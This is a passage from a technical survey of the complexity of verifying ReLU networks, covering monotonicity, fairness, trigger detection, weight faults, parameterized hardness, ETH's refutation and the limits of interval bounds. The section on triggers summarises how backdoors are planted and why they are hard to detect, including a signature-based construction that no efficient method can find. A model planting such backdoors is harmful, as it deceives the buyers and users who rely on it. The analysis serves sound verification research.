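
Wurm uses h to show that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete. Monotonicity requires that the output never fall as t rises, and here it falls exactly when the formula is satisfiable. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proved the same result, including for networks whose inputs can only be 0 or 1, so restricting the inputs in this way doesn't make the check easy.

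Regulators require monotonicity in areas such as credit scoring, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Designers can guarantee monotonicity through the architecture, for example by allowing no negative weights. This restricts what the network can learn, but they can then check the weights quickly instead of constructing a difficult proof.

To study fairness, Wurm lets t be a protected attribute with the value 0 or 1 and gives the network two class scores. The first score is always 1, and the second is 2 − 2u, where u = ReLU(g + t − 1). If the formula is unsatisfiable, u is always 0, so the second class always has the higher score. At a satisfying choice, the second score is 2 when t = 0 but 0 when t = 1, so changing the attribute changes the class. Checking what Wurm calls counterfactual fairness is therefore co-NP-complete too.

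The formula network also shows why it is hard to prove that a circuit is faithful. Suppose a proposed circuit leaves out the node g and patches it with 0, so it always outputs 0. Its output stays within 0.5 of the full network's on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking even one proposed circuit is therefore co-NP-hard, and a search has to check many. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied the search itself in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) and found many versions of it intractable. For some of these, even an approximate answer is hard to find.

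### Triggers and faulty weights

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network, such as assigning a chosen class to any image with a certain small patch, called the trigger. To find out whether a network has such a trigger, an analyst has to determine whether some patch makes the network assign the chosen class to *all* images carrying it. A robustness verifier can check this for one given patch, but the analyst still has to search the possible patches, and a patch of 30 black-or-white pixels has about a billion versions.

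Wurm proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This places it one level above NP and co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes for questions that alternate between "there is" and "for all". Most theorists doubt that the hierarchy's upper levels collapse into lower ones. If they don't, no method can solve the problem with a polynomial number of calls to an exact robustness verifier.

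The proof requires trigger pixels to come from a finite list of values. Many trigger scanners instead search over continuous values, and Wurm shows that this can give a different answer. The formula (u or not u or u) is true whether u is 0 or 1, so its network gives M = 1 in both cases. At u = ½, both u and not u count as 0, so M is 0. If a trigger is a value of u that keeps M below ½, then no black or white pixel is a trigger, but a continuous search finds a gray pixel that is. Wurm suggests that this could explain why scanners sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. It is not known whether the continuous version is equally hard.

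Stored weights can also change, through memory faults or imprecise analog chips. Two connections in a row with weights w₁ and w₂ turn an input of 1 into w₁w₂. If both weights are uncertain, a requirement such as w₁w₂ = 1 contains a product of two unknowns, which the linear constraints inside most exact verifiers can't express. Wurm proves that deciding whether some allowed change of weights produces an unsafe output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLUs and for tiny tolerances. The proof lets many weights vary at once and uses some of them on two connections, similar to how convolutional layers reuse weights. The complexity for a single faulty weight is an open question.

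### Choosing a less brittle property

Trained networks usually fail exact non-interference by tiny margins, so a fast test for it would mostly return violations too small to matter. Wurm instead proposes comparing two populations, requiring that for each input from either population, some input from the other gives nearly the same output. This property combines "for all" with "there is", so Wurm places it at the second level of the hierarchy and conjectures that it is complete for that level.

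It can also miss a strong influence. For example, the network |x − s|, with x between 0 and 1 and a protected attribute s of 0 or 1, outputs x for one group and 1 − x for the other. Both groups' outputs fill the range from 0 to 1, so the two populations look identical, but changing s alone changes every output except at x = ½. Checking the pairwise tolerance ε used for the lending rule detects this influence. The check involves only a "for all" statement about two copies of the network, so by Wurm's argument it stays in co-NP.

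### Real networks are not puzzles

Co-NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a verifier could still be fast on every network people use. Credit models, for example, are not trained to encode 3-SAT formulas. The competition results partly support this possibility. The winner settled most of the problems in time, but those problems mostly involve small networks or small input regions.

Exact verification can remain hard even when a network's weights are slightly randomised, as Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. In his model, an adversary chooses a network, random noise changes every weight and bias, and the verifier has to analyse the result. The weights lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. No exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time for every such network unless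 randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly, which is thought very unlikely.

Noise could change the answer of a direct copy of Wurm's network, because one unsatisfied clause changes the output by at most 1, while the errors from thousands of noisy weights can add up to more. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger result by Håstad, that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. With four ReLUs per clause, his network keeps the output at least m/60 (about 0.017m) from the decision threshold in both cases. The noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average. Both quantities grow with m, so the gap stays larger than the average shift, and the chance that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

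Soltanalian's theorem rules out one explanation for the verifiers' success, that any network with slightly random weights is easy to verify. Many trained networks must be manageable because of their training, their size or the questions people ask about them. The adversary still chooses the network in this theorem, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

Verifying a ReLU network can remain hard even when it has few inputs. The network is linear on each of a finite number of regions, so a verifier can list the regions and solve each one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of roughly n^(kd) regions for d inputs and k hidden layers of n units. For fixed k and d, this bound is polynomial in n, but for an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers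 of 50 units, it is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

Ideally, the number of inputs would affect only a constant factor, and the power of n would stay fixed. Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm achieves this, even for the simple task of deciding whether the output of a network with one hidden layer is ever positive, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal. Most researchers believe they differ, much as they believe that P and NP do.

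An attacker can also deliberately make a network that is hard to analyze. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check one. The altered network behaves normally unless part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. Such inputs are so rare, and so hard to construct without the secret key, that nobody can find the backdoor just by running the network. Seeing some of these inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

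An analyst with access to the weights might detect this construction by recognising the signature check. But an exact verifier that returned a triggering input would have forged a signature, so it can't be fast if the signature scheme is secure. Goldwasser and colleagues also show, as Wurm summarises it, that an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no efficient method can tell the network from an honestly trained one, even by reading the weights, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Wurm's theorem about triggers instead covers the hardest networks in general and doesn't rely on cryptography. The cryptographic result is more worrying for a buyer who receives a network from a stranger, because it describes networks that someone could deliberately supply.

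### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many papers not only show that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm but also estimate how long solving it must take. For decades they relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, under which 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(εn) time for some constant ε > 0. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, *Computational Complexity*, covered the refutation on October 28 in "The Exponential Time Refutation". According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a computer check in the proof language Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time bound than the one in OpenAI's paper, but it is still enough to refute ETH.

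Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as 2 to a power of order

n · log log n / √(log n)

This exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes ETH, but faster than any fixed power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. The algorithms therefore take far longer than polynomial time and don't settle whether P equals NP. The table shows how the refutation affects the results in this section.

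| Claim about ReLU networks | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No exact polynomial-time test for influence | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Weight noise does not make exact verification easy | NP has no fast randomised algorithms | Unaffected |
| The power of n must grow with the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unaffected |
| Listing all linear regions is close to the best possible method | ETH | Lost its support |

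Froese and colleagues derived the last claim from ETH before the refutation, but it may still be true. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a replacement assumption by Szeider about finding a clique, a group of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. It implies that the power of n in the running time for finding a clique of k points must grow in proportion to k. Froese and colleagues' proof starts from a version of the clique problem and uses a number of inputs proportional to k, so the new assumption should restore their claim. The assumption is newer than ETH, though, and researchers have had little time to try to refute it.

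Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) and is consistent with the new algorithms. They show that many estimates based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

None of this makes verifiers faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. Even with Majdoddin's improvements and only one clause per variable, the formula needs about 2⁴²⁰ (roughly 10¹²⁶) clauses. OpenAI's algorithm needs far more. The hardness proofs also translate formulas into networks, not the reverse, so a faster way to solve formulas doesn't automatically speed up the analysis of networks.

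### What fast bounds cannot prove

Fast bounds miss some true properties, and with intervals, careful choice of the network cannot always prevent this, even for a single input. The function |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so intervals give the sum a range of [0, 2], although the true range is [0, 1].

Another network for the same function might give tighter interval bounds on this range, but no network gives exact bounds on every range. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves a related limit for classifiers. For some datasets of only three points on a line, there is no ReLU network for which interval analysis can prove every property of the classification that should be provable.

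Linear bounds are exact for |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the same range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When these bounds are added, the x terms cancel and the sum is at most 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be written as a network that linear bounds analyse exactly.

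With two inputs, even the larger of two numbers causes trouble:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

If x and y lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2 on the output, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. An alarm that sounds only when the output exceeds 1.2 will therefore never sound, so neither input influences it, but the bound is too loose to prove this.

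Baader and colleagues prove that rewriting the network cannot solve the problem. For any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y), bounding each ReLU separately gives an inexact output range for some box of inputs. This holds even for the tightest such bounds, which enclose each undecided ReLU in a triangle. The result is surprising because the exact range is easy to find by hand. The function never falls when an input rises, so its values at the lowest and highest corners of the box give the range.

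A verifier can avoid this problem by splitting the region into x ≥ y and x < y, because the ReLU's input doesn't change sign within either part. It can also bound several ReLUs together, which takes more computation but allows exact analysis of every piecewise linear function of one input. Baader and colleagues suggest studying such methods for functions of several inputs.

The limit applies only to exactness. Earlier work shows that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function so that interval analysis bounds its outputs to within that error. Interval analysis can therefore prove a property that holds with some margin, given a suitable network. But that network may be very different from one already trained, and in existing networks the errors from bounding many ReLUs build up from layer to layer.

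### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Developers who control the training can aim for such a network from the start. In certified training, the program computes bounds on the outputs for a region around each training example. It uses these bounds to calculate an upper limit on the worst error in that region, and adjusts the weights to lower this limit instead of the error at the example alone.

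In the example from the introduction, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2) and ReLU(x1) give the same output for inputs between 0 and 1. If x1 is fixed and x2 varies, interval analysis gives a wide range for the first network and an exact value for the second. An ordinary training loss is the same for both, but training on interval bounds favours the second, where the bounds immediately prove that x2 has no influence.

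The same mechanism also makes the network less accurate. Interval analysis multiplies the width of a value's range by the absolute size of each connection's weight, then adds the widths of everything that enters a unit. If two connections with weights 3 and −3 carry the same value into a unit, they cancel in the real network, but interval analysis gives their sum a range six times as wide as the original value's. Training on these bounds therefore pushes the network towards small weights and away from computations that rely on cancellation, even where these would make it more accurate. Baader and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy as severe.

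Networks trained with intervals have consistently turned out better than those trained with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds should interfere less. Baader and colleagues cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter bounds respond to changes in the weights in ways that make them harder to optimise. A better optimisation method might therefore make networks trained with tighter bounds more accurate. For several inputs, however, the result about max(x, y) limits what even the tightest bounds on single ReLUs could achieve.

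Certified training also usually computes its bounds over small regions around training examples. This may make it easier to prove that a small disturbance leaves a classification unchanged, but it helps less with questions about the whole input space, such as whether altitude can ever change a runway warning. It cannot help a buyer who receives a finished network unless the buyer retrains it.
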